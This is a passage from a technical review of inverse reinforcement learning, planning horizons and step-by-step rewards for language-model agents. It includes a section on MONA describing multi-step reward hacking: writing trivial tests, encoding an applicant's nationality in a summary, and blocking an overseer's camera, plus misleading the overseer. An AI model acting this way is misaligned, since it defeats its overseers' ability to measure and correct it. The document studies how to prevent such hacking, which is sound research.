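They prove that in deterministic environments, if the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers that reward and h recovers V*, each up to an added constant. A designer could therefore use g as the reward in a new environment, and h as a potential for a short-horizon planner in the original one. In tasks that end, the constants matter because either one can change how attractive it is to end the episode.

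The proof also requires every pair of states to be linked, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. The corridor doesn't meet this requirement, because most of its squares lead to only one other square. It would if the agent could stand still.

In random tasks with 16 states, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, which still led to optimal behaviour after the transitions changed. A version whose reward could also depend on the action learned a shaped advantage. Under the new transitions, an agent using that reward did only slightly better than one acting at random.

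In a harder test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running normally, then disabled and shrank two of its legs and trained a new policy. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to crawl forward and scored 130. With the true reward it scored 316, and a policy that had imitated the healthy ant scored −59.

Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the environment stays the same. In a simulated half-cheetah running task, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions and 892 with a state-only reward. The expert scored 1,811.

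### The expert's horizon and the agent's horizon

An IRL algorithm also has to assume how far ahead the expert looks. In the corridor, an expert planning with H = 1 would go left because the prize on the right is beyond its horizon. An algorithm that assumed unlimited lookahead would instead conclude that the prize is worth at most 0.152, because a larger prize would make going right the better choice.

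A wrong horizon can also be useful. Suppose a controller is designed to bring a number x to zero. On each step it adds u to x and incurs a penalty of ½qx′² + ½u², where x′ is the new value and q is the weight on its penalty. The best action is u = −kx for some gain k. With one step of planning, k = q/(1 + q), so q = 1 gives a gain of 0.5. Planning two steps ahead includes the next step's penalty, which raises the gain to 0.6, and unlimited planning raises it to 0.618.

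Now suppose an expert with q = 1 plans two steps ahead, but the algorithm assumes it plans only one. From the expert's gain of 0.6, the algorithm infers q = 1.5. This is 50 per cent higher than the expert's true q, but a one-step controller that uses it as a surrogate cost will act exactly like the expert. The additional 0.5 accounts for the cost of the second step.

The algorithm should therefore assume the expert's horizon if the designer wants to find out what the expert wants, and the agent's horizon if the designer wants a limited agent to act like the expert.

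### A shorter horizon when demonstrations are scarce

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu give a different reason for using a short horizon, which is that it may reduce overfitting. Let γ₀ be the expert's discount factor and γ̂ the one used in IRL, both to learn the reward and to plan with it. With N demonstrated decisions, they state that with probability at least 1 − δ the resulting policy's loss is at most

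[2R_max/(1 − γ̂)²] × √(log(|S||Π|/2δ) / 2N) + R_max [1/(1 − γ₀) − 1/(1 − γ̂)]

Π is the set of policies that can be optimal at γ̂. This bound is almost the same as the one Jiang and colleagues derived for planners with an estimated model. Here the first term, which grows with γ̂, is the error from having few demonstrations, and the second is again the loss from planning with a short horizon.

With R_max = 1, the bound can be written as 2cx² − x + 1/(1 − γ₀), where x = 1/(1 − γ̂) is the effective horizon and c is the square root in the original bound. If the number of policies is held fixed, the bound is lowest at x = 1/(4c), so the best effective horizon grows with the square root of N. With 100 states, nine actions, δ = 0.05 and every possible policy counted, the best γ̂ is about 0.87 for 100,000 decisions and 0.96 for a million. At γ₀ = 0.99, the bound for 100,000 decisions still allows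 a loss of 96 out of a possible 100, so it is a poor guide to actual losses.

The proof also has gaps. The error threshold derived in the appendix grows with the square root of N, whereas the first part of the bound shrinks with it. Another problem concerns the size of Π. Xu and colleagues argue that only one policy can be optimal at γ̂ = 0 and that the number rises steeply with γ̂. This is true if each state's best immediate action is fixed in advance. But in IRL the reward is not fixed, and any policy can be made optimal even at γ̂ = 0 by giving its action in each state the highest immediate reward. Their case for a shorter horizon therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

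They used four tasks, each with nine actions per state and a 10 per cent chance of a random move:

| Task | States | Objective reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 100 | 1 at each of 4 goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 225 | 1 at each of 6 goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 100 | 3 or 1 at each of 10 objects, depending on colour |
| Objectworld-nonlinear | 100 | 1 near objects of both colours, −1 near only the second colour, 0 elsewhere |

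Each task had ten randomly generated versions, and the learned policy was scored by the number of states in which it chose a different action from the expert. One of the two algorithms, based on linear programming, used discount factors below the expert's 0.99. The other, maximum entropy IRL, which looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, used planning windows shorter than the expert's 20 steps.

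For both algorithms, the best horizon was shorter than the expert's in all four tasks and at every amount of data. With few demonstrations, the number of errors generally fell as the horizon grew, then rose sharply. At a very short horizon, the algorithm mostly matches individual decisions and learns little about states the expert never visited. A longer horizon lets it extend what it has learned to nearby states, but one that is too long also spreads its mistakes.

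The best horizon was long when demonstrations were very scarce, fell sharply as their number increased, and then gradually rose again, whereas the bound suggests it should simply grow with the amount of data. Xu and colleagues suggest that with almost no data, the ability to extrapolate matters more than avoiding overfitting.

A designer therefore can't determine the best horizon from the bound, but can find it by cross-validation. Xu and colleagues compared 20 randomly chosen discount factors, holding back 20 per cent of the demonstrations for validation. This worked almost as well as choosing the discount factor with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

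The tests have two limitations. Counting wrong actions does not measure lost reward, because a harmless detour counts as much as a disastrous turn. In the maximum entropy tests, the expert also produced new demonstrations for each window length. The total number of demonstrated states stayed about the same, so shorter windows came with more starting points, which may have improved their results.

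### Receding Horizon IRL

Large continuous tasks provide a practical reason for a short window, because solving the whole task for every candidate reward takes too long. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by comparing the controller with the expert over K steps at a time. Their cost function adds a neural network's score for each state to a fixed quadratic cost for control effort. From the controller's current state at time t, the algorithm does the following:

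1. It takes the pieces of the expert's trajectories that start at time t and last up to K steps.

2. It draws many random control sequences of length K around its current plan and runs each one in a simulator.

3. It weights the sequences by e^(−total cost/λ), adjusted for how it drew them, so that cheap sequences count most. The setting λ controls how strongly it favours them.

4. It updates the network's parameters θ with the gradient (1/λ) × [average of ∂S/∂θ over the expert's pieces − weighted average of ∂S/∂θ over the sampled sequences], where S is the total state cost of a sequence.

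5. It averages the sequences by weight to get a new plan, carries out the first control and moves on to the next time step.

Step 4 lowers the cost of states the expert visits and raises the cost of states the controller chooses. Suppose each step on grass adds θ to the cost. If the expert's pieces average two such steps and the controller's average five, the bracket is 2 − 5 = −3. Gradient descent moves θ against the gradient, so θ rises and the cost of grass increases.

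The algorithm needs only the expert's states, not its controls, but the simulator must be able to restart from any state the controller reaches.

Xu, Gao and Hsu prove that small errors in each window add up at most linearly over a task. If the controller's distribution of K-step plans differs from the expert's by less than ε at every step, the distributions of states they visit differ by less than T√(ε/2), where T is the length of the task. The difference between the state distributions can't exceed 1, so for T = 1,000 the result is informative only if ε is below 0.000002. The proof also assumes that the controller can always get back to the expert's distribution of states in one step, which an agent that has gone left in the corridor can't do.

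They tested the method on six simulated tasks, with ten runs each and random noise in the controls. The table gives the return as a fraction of the expert's return at the same noise level. It leaves out the pendulum task, where negative returns make the fractions hard to interpret. f-IRL, another IRL method, matches the distribution of states over the whole task.

| Task | No noise: receding horizon, f-IRL, AIRL | Strong noise: receding horizon, f-IRL, AIRL |
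|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 1.05, 0.76, 0.74 | 1.20, 0.74, 0.58 |
| Hopper | 0.95, 0.96, 0.01 | 0.96, 0.43, 0.01 |
| Walker | 0.99, 0.99, 0.00 | 0.95, 0.78, 0.00 |
| Ant | 0.86, 0.87, 0.17 | 0.91, 0.78, 0.00 |
| Car racing from images | 0.40, 0.09, 0.00 | 0.19, 0.00, 0.00 |

Without noise, matching short windows worked about as well as f-IRL on the three walking and hopping robots, and better on the other two tasks. Its lead grew with noise, which its cost function explicitly models. The fractions for strong noise can make a method look better than it is, because noise also lowered the expert's return, from 5,759 to 253 on the ant. AIRL did much worse here than in its original tests, where it reached about 80 per cent of the expert's score on an ant, so the comparison may depend on the implementation.

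The window length mattered a great deal on the hopper, whose task lasts 1,000 steps:

| Window K | Final return | Training steps needed to pass 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,100 | never reached |
| 20 | 3,072 | under 1 million |
| 100 | 3,083 | over 10 million |

The expert earned a reward of 3,222. With K = 5, the controller earned only a third as much, even though the algorithm had learned a cost specifically for a five-step window. Fitting the reward to the agent's horizon therefore doesn't always make up for a short horizon. The surrogate rewards that Tessler and Mannor learned had the same weakness when the horizon was very short.

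Xu, Gao and Hsu warn that a cost learned this way may depend on the optimiser used to learn it. That is a drawback for a designer who wants to know the expert's goals or use the cost with another controller. It matters less if the same controller will use the cost afterwards.

### Identifying the cost of a short-sighted expert

The expert may itself replan over a short window. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, work out what an observer can learn from such an expert in a case simple enough for exact answers. The system is linear, x′ = Ax + Bu, where x is now a list of n state variables and u a list of m controls. The cost of each step is

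½x′ᵀQx′ + ½uᵀRu + qᵀx′ + rᵀu

Q and R are matrices that set the quadratic costs, and q and r are lists of weights for linear costs. The observer knows A, B and the length of the expert's window, but sees only the first action of each plan.

That first action always has the form u = Mx + b, where the matrix M and the vector b depend on the costs. M and b together contain m(n + 1) numbers, so the observer can't identify more than m(n + 1) unknown cost coefficients, however long the expert acts. Without linear costs, b is zero and the limit is mn. K observations contain only Km numbers, so the observer also can't identify more than Km coefficients. Staying within both limits doesn't guarantee that the cost is identifiable. It is identifiable exactly when only one set of coefficients reproduces every observed action.

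The expert's actions at two states determine its actions everywhere on the line through them, and its actions at three states not on one line determine its actions on the whole plane through them. Another observation helps only if it lies off that line or plane. Any cost that reproduces the observed actions therefore also predicts the expert's actions exactly everywhere on the line or plane, even if it is the wrong cost. Elsewhere, the prediction error is at most the distance from the line or plane times the error in M.

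If only the linear costs q and r are unknown, the observer can learn everything possible about them from one exact observation. The observer can never fully identify both costs, but can still predict the expert's action in every state.

These guarantees assume that the expert keeps the same window. Jin and colleagues tested a change of window by simulation, with two state variables and one control. They recorded eight actions of an expert that planned 10 steps ahead, inferred Q, and predicted what the expert would do in 1,000 new states if it planned only 4 or 2 steps ahead. The table gives the average error in the predicted action:

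| Method | 4 steps ahead | 2 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Infers a cost, models the replanning | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Infers a cost, treats the record as one long plan | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Fits the expert's actions directly | 0.70 | 1.86 |

The inferred cost transferred better than a direct copy of the expert's actions because the observer could plan again with the new window. When Jin and colleagues added 5 per cent noise to the actions, the two methods that infer a cost did about equally well. The observer could not identify Q even from perfect data, because Q has three unknown coefficients here and the limit is two. A cost can therefore predict reasonably well at another horizon without being the true one, although the errors grew as the new window differed more from the original.

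Making an agent with a short planning horizon act like the expert may require a cost function other than the true one. This is a different problem from predicting what the expert would do with a shorter horizon.

### People whose foresight varies

Human experts may look further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) extends AIRL to allow for this. The algorithm learns one reward and several policies, each trained on the reward summed over a different number of steps. Another network then learns how much weight to give each policy in each state.

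They leave out AIRL's shaping term because, over a window of h steps, it would put a leaf evaluation inside the reward. Instead, each policy has its own learned estimate of the value beyond its window. The policies can therefore still account for what happens after h steps, and h only sets how much they rely on summed rewards rather than the learned estimate.

Kim and colleagues tested this on records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each method's most likely action matched the person's choice in new episodes:

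| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 55% | 63% |
| One fixed depth | 61% | 65% |
| Depth varies with the state | 65% | 72% |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 69% | 79% |

Direct imitation predicted individual actions best, as expected, since it was trained only for that. Most of the gain over standard AIRL came from fixing a single depth in the crossing task and from letting the depth vary in the overtaking task. A single short window can be enough for some purposes. Kim and colleagues cite a large study of route prediction in which IRL with a ten-step window did at least as well as IRL with an unlimited one.

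A planner that looked one step ahead (H = 1) and used only the reward learned in the crossing task would tend to walk into traffic. Kim and colleagues sorted the situations into ten groups by the person's position on the road and the distance to the nearest car. In all ten, the reward for stepping forward was higher than the reward for waiting, yet in six of them people waited more often than they stepped forward. The reward fits this behaviour only when combined with the policies' estimates of what happens next.

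## Step-by-step rewards for language-model agents

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent built on such a model also calls tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and one task can take dozens of calls and tens of thousands of tokens. Although the model may reason far ahead, training it is difficult because the only feedback on all these steps is often a single pass or fail at the end. A reward for each step gives feedback sooner after each action.

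In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the attempt gets that advantage. If all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model passes each attempt with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TEV* that, with eight attempts, this happens in 66 per cent of groups at p = 0.05 and 92 per cent at p = 0.01.

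### Reading a reward off a fine-tuned model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on an expert's responses by raising the probability of each token the expert wrote. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, show that the fine-tuned model also contains a reward for every token. Like AIRL, their method assumes that the expert picks each token with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the token's value. Then

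log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far, a is the next token, π(a|s) is the probability the fine-tuned model gives it, and V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over all possible tokens. Writing a token always leads to the same next state, s′, which is the old text with the token added. Without discounting, Q(s, a) is therefore r(s, a) + V(s′), and

log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

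This is the expert's reward plus potential-based shaping with V as the potential. It is also the advantage, the reward that led a planner with H = 1 to the far end of the corridor. Fine-tuning determines the log-probabilities but not how they divide into r and V, so the usual ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning remains.

A log-probability is never above zero, so each extra token lowers the total, and a model that maximised it would learn to stop early. Li and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

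reward = log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

If the finished model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the halfway copy gives it 0.3, the reward is log 2, or 0.69; if the probabilities are swapped, it is −0.69. The reward is therefore positive for tokens that the second half of fine-tuning made more likely. It is no longer the expert's reward plus a potential, so the invariance theorem does not apply.

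The model then writes its own responses to the same prompts, and training credits each token with the sum of the rewards from that token to the end. Li and colleagues tested this on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100,000 demonstrations. Another language model, GPT-4o, compared the responses with those of the fine-tuned model, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement. These are the win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts:

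| Model | Reward at every token | Same total, paid at the end | Every token, no halfway copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 60.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 49.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 48.1% |

Rewarding every token also beat rewarding only at the end on the two other prompt sets, for all four models. The two schemes have the same expected gradient, because a token cannot affect rewards that came before it. Rewarding every token only removes the noise that those earlier rewards would add. Most of the models scored a few points higher with per-token rewards, but Mistral improved from training only when it had them.

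The token rewards did not make a short horizon work as well as a long one. When Li and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 1 towards 0.93, which gives an effective horizon of about 14 tokens, win rates fell for every model.

### Training a critic on good and bad solutions

A critic is a second model that scores the first one's work. The simplest way to train one from demonstrations is to have it tell expert text from model text, as AIRL's discriminator does with actions. With language, the critic could do this by recognising the expert's style, without judging the reasoning. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore sort solutions mainly by their final answer. Their method, R-AIRL, repeats these steps:

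1. The model writes several solutions to each problem.

2. The algorithm puts the expert's solutions in the "good" set, together with any model solutions that reach the expert's answer. The "bad" set contains the other model solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with errors inserted.

3. The critic learns to estimate, at each scored token, the probability D that the solution belongs to the good set. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which is 0 at D = 0.5 and 2.2 at D = 0.9.

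4. The model trains on its own solutions with GRPO, using the average of these rewards.

They tried critics that score only the last token, every 15th token or every token. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems:

| Model | Fine-tuning only | Last token | Every 15th | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
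| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |

On the other two benchmarks, which cover medical and general scientific questions, the last-token version scored within 4 points of fine-tuning. Overall, it was the best of the three versions in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the densest version's instability to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens.

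These results provide little evidence about step-by-step credit, though. Step 4 averages the token rewards over the whole solution and gives every token the same advantage, so even with the densest critic, the training signal doesn't identify which step of the solution to change.

The dense critic's rewards did contain information about where an error occurred. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. The drop fell within one token of the change in 48 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. The critic had trained on expert solutions with inserted errors, so natural mistakes may be harder to locate.

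*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also alternates between training a critic and training a model. The critic learns to raise its average score on expert solutions and lower it on the model's failed ones. Failed solutions count most when the critic scores them highly relative to how likely the model was to write them. The method adds the model's correct solutions to the expert solutions, which made training more stable. The model's reward depends mostly on whether its final answer is correct, with the critic's score added at a weight of 0.05 or 0.1.

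The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote four solutions to each of 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 coding problems. The table compares average scores with those of the same training algorithm using only the final result:

| Model | Mathematics: final result only, with critic | Coding: final result only, with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.7, 33.5 | 24.1, 27.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.4, 41.6 | 35.5, 39.8 |

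Most of the smaller model's gain in mathematics comes from one 30-problem exam, on which it solved three problems instead of one. Training it on mathematics took 13.3 hours with the critic and 9 without, and the simpler method did not get the extra 4.3 hours in the comparison.

A more direct test of what step rewards are for used problems that the 4-billion-parameter model could not solve before this training. Accuracy barely moved for a long time when the reward was only pass or fail, but it began to rise early and ended higher when the critic's score was used instead. The critic had learned from experts who could solve such problems, so it could rank failed attempts that would all receive the same pass-or-fail reward.

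### Paying for partial progress

A critic can misjudge a step. Hu and colleagues avoid this in TEV by building each task backwards from a complete answer. For example, a program generates a correct retail database, then exports the data as files and damages them in known ways. The agent has to rebuild the database. Because the correct result of every stage is known, the program can measure progress after each turn.

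The potential Φ is a weighted sum of scores for the stages and runs from 0 to 1. A stage's score can't exceed that of any stage it depends on, so a correct summary of a wrong table earns nothing. The change in potential on each turn, multiplied by 0.25, is the reward for that turn. With no discounting, the changes telescope, and an attempt earns in total

R = [1 if it passes, otherwise 0] + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

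Ordinary shaping sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode. Here, that would make every failed attempt's total reward zero again, leaving GRPO no difference between them to learn from. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the final potential, although it is the same leftover term that misled the agent in Grześ's two-goal example.

Some of the theorem's protection still holds. An attempt that passes earns 1.25 and one that fails earns at most 0.25, so a failed attempt never earns more than a successful one. Undoing and redoing work earns nothing, and the order of the steps doesn't affect the reward. But the reward can misrank two policies that both fail often. Suppose one policy passes 10 per cent of the time and its failures end at Φ = 0.9, while another passes 20 per cent of the time and its failures end at Φ = 0. The first earns 0.125 + 0.2025 = 0.33 on average and the second earns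 0.25, so training favours the less successful policy. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

When every attempt in a group fails, training compares the attempts only by Φ, however small its weight. An error in Φ would then fully determine what the model learns from that group. Every task therefore has to pass automatic checks, including 14 attempts to cheat that must all score zero.

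The progress reward did provide a training signal. On variants of the database task, 192 attempts by an untrained and a trained model all failed to earn the final reward, but Φ differed between attempts in all 24 groups. A training step also took 9.0 GPU-hours with the progress reward, compared with 16.7 with pass or fail alone.

The evidence for better final performance is weaker. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.29 on a benchmark of long computing and mathematics tasks, compared with 0.25 after training on pass or fail. Within five attempts it fully solved 11 per cent of the tasks instead of 6 per cent, a difference of about one task. A version that used Φ itself as the reward on each turn and ignored all later rewards also scored 0.29, but solved no more tasks than the pass-or-fail version. It kept rewarding the agent for staying in a good state, and more of its attempts ran out of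 space before the agent submitted an answer.

After training, a larger model with 27 billion parameters solved 28 per cent of tasks within five attempts, up from 17 per cent. This gain combines the effects of the new tasks and the new reward. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also solved 28 per cent within five attempts, but they averaged 28 per cent on a single attempt, compared with 16 per cent for the trained model.

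Formal proofs allow exact feedback without a prepared answer. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) use the proof checker Lean to score each step of a failed proof. Steps before the first error get one score and all later steps get another. Each step receives credit only for its own score, in addition to the usual advantage for the whole proof. They tried summing later rewards, but training became unstable. With 64 attempts per theorem, their method raised one model's score on the MiniF2F benchmark from 56.7 to 59.2 per cent, but its score on another benchmark, ProofNet, stayed at about 19 per cent. Training with step scores beat training on the final result alone in most settings.

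### Four ways to grade a travel plan

More detailed feedback does not always help. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, compared four rewards on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary. The itinerary has to make sense and meet the user's requirements, such as a budget. The four rewards were:

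- **Dense:** the share of common-sense checks passed and the share of user requirements met, plus bonuses for passing all of either group and for overall success.

- **Semi-sparse:** only those bonuses.

- **Sparse:** 1 for overall success and 0 otherwise.

- **Staged:** dense at first, moving to sparse during training.

All four grade the finished itinerary, so "dense" here means a finer grade at the end and not a reward for each step. Before this training, every model learned from about 1,200 successful demonstrations. The table gives the success rate on 1,000 new travel tasks, followed by the average score on seven sets of factual questions that the agent answered by searching Wikipedia:

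| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.9, 11.5 | 12.2, 30.7 | 19.7, 41.9 |
| Dense | 33.1, 24.3 | 47.0, 31.6 | 62.8, 36.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1, 25.6 | 48.2, 34.2 | 58.9, 42.9 |
| Sparse | 33.8, 21.8 | 46.6, 31.6 | 60.9, 38.7 |
| Staged | 34.9, 16.9 | 49.9, 35.0 | 57.0, 41.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged rewards, larger ones do best with dense rewards, and a sparse reward alone is not enough. But the differences on travel tasks are small. The sparse reward came second for both the smallest and the largest model, and was within 3.3 points of the best reward at each size.

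It probably did so well partly because the models had already learned to succeed sometimes. At a pass rate of 19.7 per cent, only about 17 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain no success. The agents in TEV started from much lower pass rates. Easier tasks have a similar effect. With the staged reward, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 49.9 per cent after training on a mix of easy and hard tasks, but only 25.9 per cent after training on hard ones alone.

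The dense reward lowered the largest model's score on the factual questions from 41.9 to 36.7. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the travel task. But the sparse reward also lowered the score, to 38.7, so the dense reward's extra detail can't fully explain the drop. Only the semi-sparse reward came first or second on these questions at every model size.

### Short-sighted training on purpose

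The methods so far try to connect early steps to late results. A designer may want to cut this connection if the final reward is one that an agent could game. In MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, training gives a step no credit for anything that happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind choose each action to maximise

immediate reward + approval

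where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer may be a person, a hand-written rule or a model trained on human ratings.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps work together to earn a high reward in a way the designer would not want. They tested it in three environments:

- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model first writes test cases for a programming problem and earns a reward if they are correct. It then writes code and earns a reward if the code passes those tests. The hack is to write tests so simple that almost any code passes.

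- **Reviewing loans.** A model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from its own summary. Nationality affects the measured result, so the hack is to hide it in the summary in coded form.

- **Blocks and a camera.** An agent in a small grid earns a reward for delivering a block and should deliver only one. The hack is to block the camera that watches it and then deliver a second.

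Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the hack in all three environments, and MONA led to it in none. In the coding task, with ten runs per method, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned a high measured reward but wrote code that did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. Models trained with MONA earned less reward but did much better on those tests.

The monitor's penalty for mentioning nationality does not explain the coded summaries. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results were almost the same. They suspect that earlier safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly. In the grid, MONA also removed the hack from an agent that already used it when training began.

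Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action. The proof covers only the incentives created by MONA training, so a model could still scheme over long horizons if it learned to do so elsewhere.

### Who has to predict the consequences

One objection to MONA is that it moves the hardest part of the work from the agent to the overseer. Suppose an agent sends an email whose value will be clear only when the reply arrives. In ordinary training, the designer can wait for the reply before giving a reward, and the algorithm then credits the email for it. With MONA, the overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it.

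The agent therefore cannot learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. For example, the Go program AlphaGo once played a move that baffled top players but later turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who rated each move would have given it a low rating.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. They argue that rewarding a strategy people don't understand is safe only if the reward is correct, as it is in Go. If the reward may be wrong, a baffling plan with a high score might be brilliant or a reward hack, and people may be unable to tell which. Someone has to predict the plan's consequences, and leaving that to the agent means trusting the reward that is in doubt. The overseer can also take much more time than the agent, since training can wait for a panel of experts or a whole research project. In their experiments, even noisy approval could work well.

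This reply is convincing for tasks where people can recognise a useful step. It is weaker for tasks whose value lies in plans that no overseer would think of, where the loss of performance may be large. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities. They did not recommend it for the systems of the day because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

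### Why approval must not be learned from outcomes

It would be cheaper to replace the overseer with a model that has learned, from finished attempts, which steps lead to high final rewards. This would bring the hack back. Suppose the two ways of writing tests in the coding environment have these values:

| First step | Immediate reward | Overseer's approval | Later reward for the code |
|---|---|---|---|
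| Thorough tests | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Trivial tests | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Ordinary training adds the later reward, giving thorough tests a total of 1.6 and trivial tests 2, so it favours trivial tests. MONA adds the approval instead, giving thorough tests 1.8 and trivial tests 1.1, so it favours thorough tests. A model trained on outcomes would predict later rewards of 0.6 for thorough tests and 1 for trivial ones. Using these predictions as approval would return the totals to 1.6 and 2, so training would favour trivial tests even though it still optimised one step at a time.

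If the reward for a step includes the true value of what follows, short-sighted and far-sighted agents prefer the same actions, as in the corridor. A designer who trusts the objective reward wants this agreement. But if the reward can be gamed, the value of what follows includes what the agent gains by gaming it.

Farquhar and colleagues require that approval of an agent's action not depend on what actually happened afterward, and they found that multi-step hacking can return when it does. A highly accurate simulator would cause the same problem, because rating its forecasts is like rating the outcomes themselves. Rating each step only after an attempt ends would also let a misleading result raise the ratings of the steps that led to it.

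The critics in R-AIRL and rePIRL would be risky sources of approval for this reason, since both learn from whether the model's own attempts reached the right answer. The reward in *Beyond Imitation* comes only from the expert's responses, so the agent's outcomes can't affect it. But the paper's training method credits each token with all later rewards, which restores the long-range incentive. To use that reward as MONA requires, a designer would have to optimise each step only for its own reward.

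## Finding the fault and testing the learned reward

An agent may miss a distant reward because its planning horizon is too short, but also because its model is wrong, its optimiser stops too early or it has had too little training. The designer can run a few tests to tell these causes apart before spending time on a new reward.

### Is the horizon the problem?

Each test changes one part of the agent and measures the objective reward. The designer can run the tests offline, where a plan can take a minute instead of a millisecond.

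1. Raise the lookahead depth H, or the discount factor γ for a learner, and leave the reward alone. Try several values, because the improvement may come all at once, as it does in the corridor at H = 5. A rise in objective reward means the short horizon was costing the agent something. If there is no rise, the horizon may still be too short, since deeper planning also gives model errors more room.

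2. Return to the original depth and add an accurate leaf evaluation, for example by running a long, slow plan from each leaf. If the agent now does well, it only lacked information about what comes after the window. If it still does badly, the fault is inside the window.

3. Keep the leaf evaluation and replace the learned model with the true one, which is usually a simulator. Any improvement shows what the model errors were costing.

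4. Keep both changes and restart the optimiser from several plans, including one that is known to be good. If the planner scores that plan above the one it found by itself, its optimiser stopped too early.

Testing a learner also requires training it for longer with the same reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated hopping robot for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000, and its average return rose from 453 to 882. When they used the extra 600 episodes to redesign the reward instead, its average return reached only 525.

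| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate leaf evaluation helps | The window leaves out later rewards | A potential or a terminal cost |
| The true model helps | Model errors | More data, a shorter horizon, or a reward tuned in the true environment |
| Different starting plans lead to different scores | Local optima | Several restarts, or new cost weights |
| Small changes to a plan never change its score | A flat reward | A feature with a slope |
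| Longer training helps | Too little training | More episodes, or shaping to speed up learning |

These tests can miss the fault in a controller that does not account for being able to replan later, like the car that braked because it could not predict which lane would be free. Searching directly over cost weights can still help in such cases.

### Scoring the surrogate

The designer should judge a surrogate only by the objective reward its agent earns, which requires keeping the two rewards separate. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. In 13 of them, the reward included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane. None of the eight they examined closely from these 13 explained which part of the reward was the real goal and which was guidance. Eight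 teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the agent behaved well enough.

Knox and colleagues advise against tuning the true reward based on the agent's performance, but they accept tuning a separate shaping reward. Their advice is therefore compatible with the optimal reward problem. The designer should fix the true reward before searching for a surrogate and not change it during the search.

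They also suggest a check that needs no training, which is to take two runs where people clearly prefer one and see whether the preferred one gets the higher reward. For example, a car that stays parked should score higher than one that crashes halfway to its destination. For an agent with short lookahead, the designer should compare H-step stretches, because the agent never compares whole drives.

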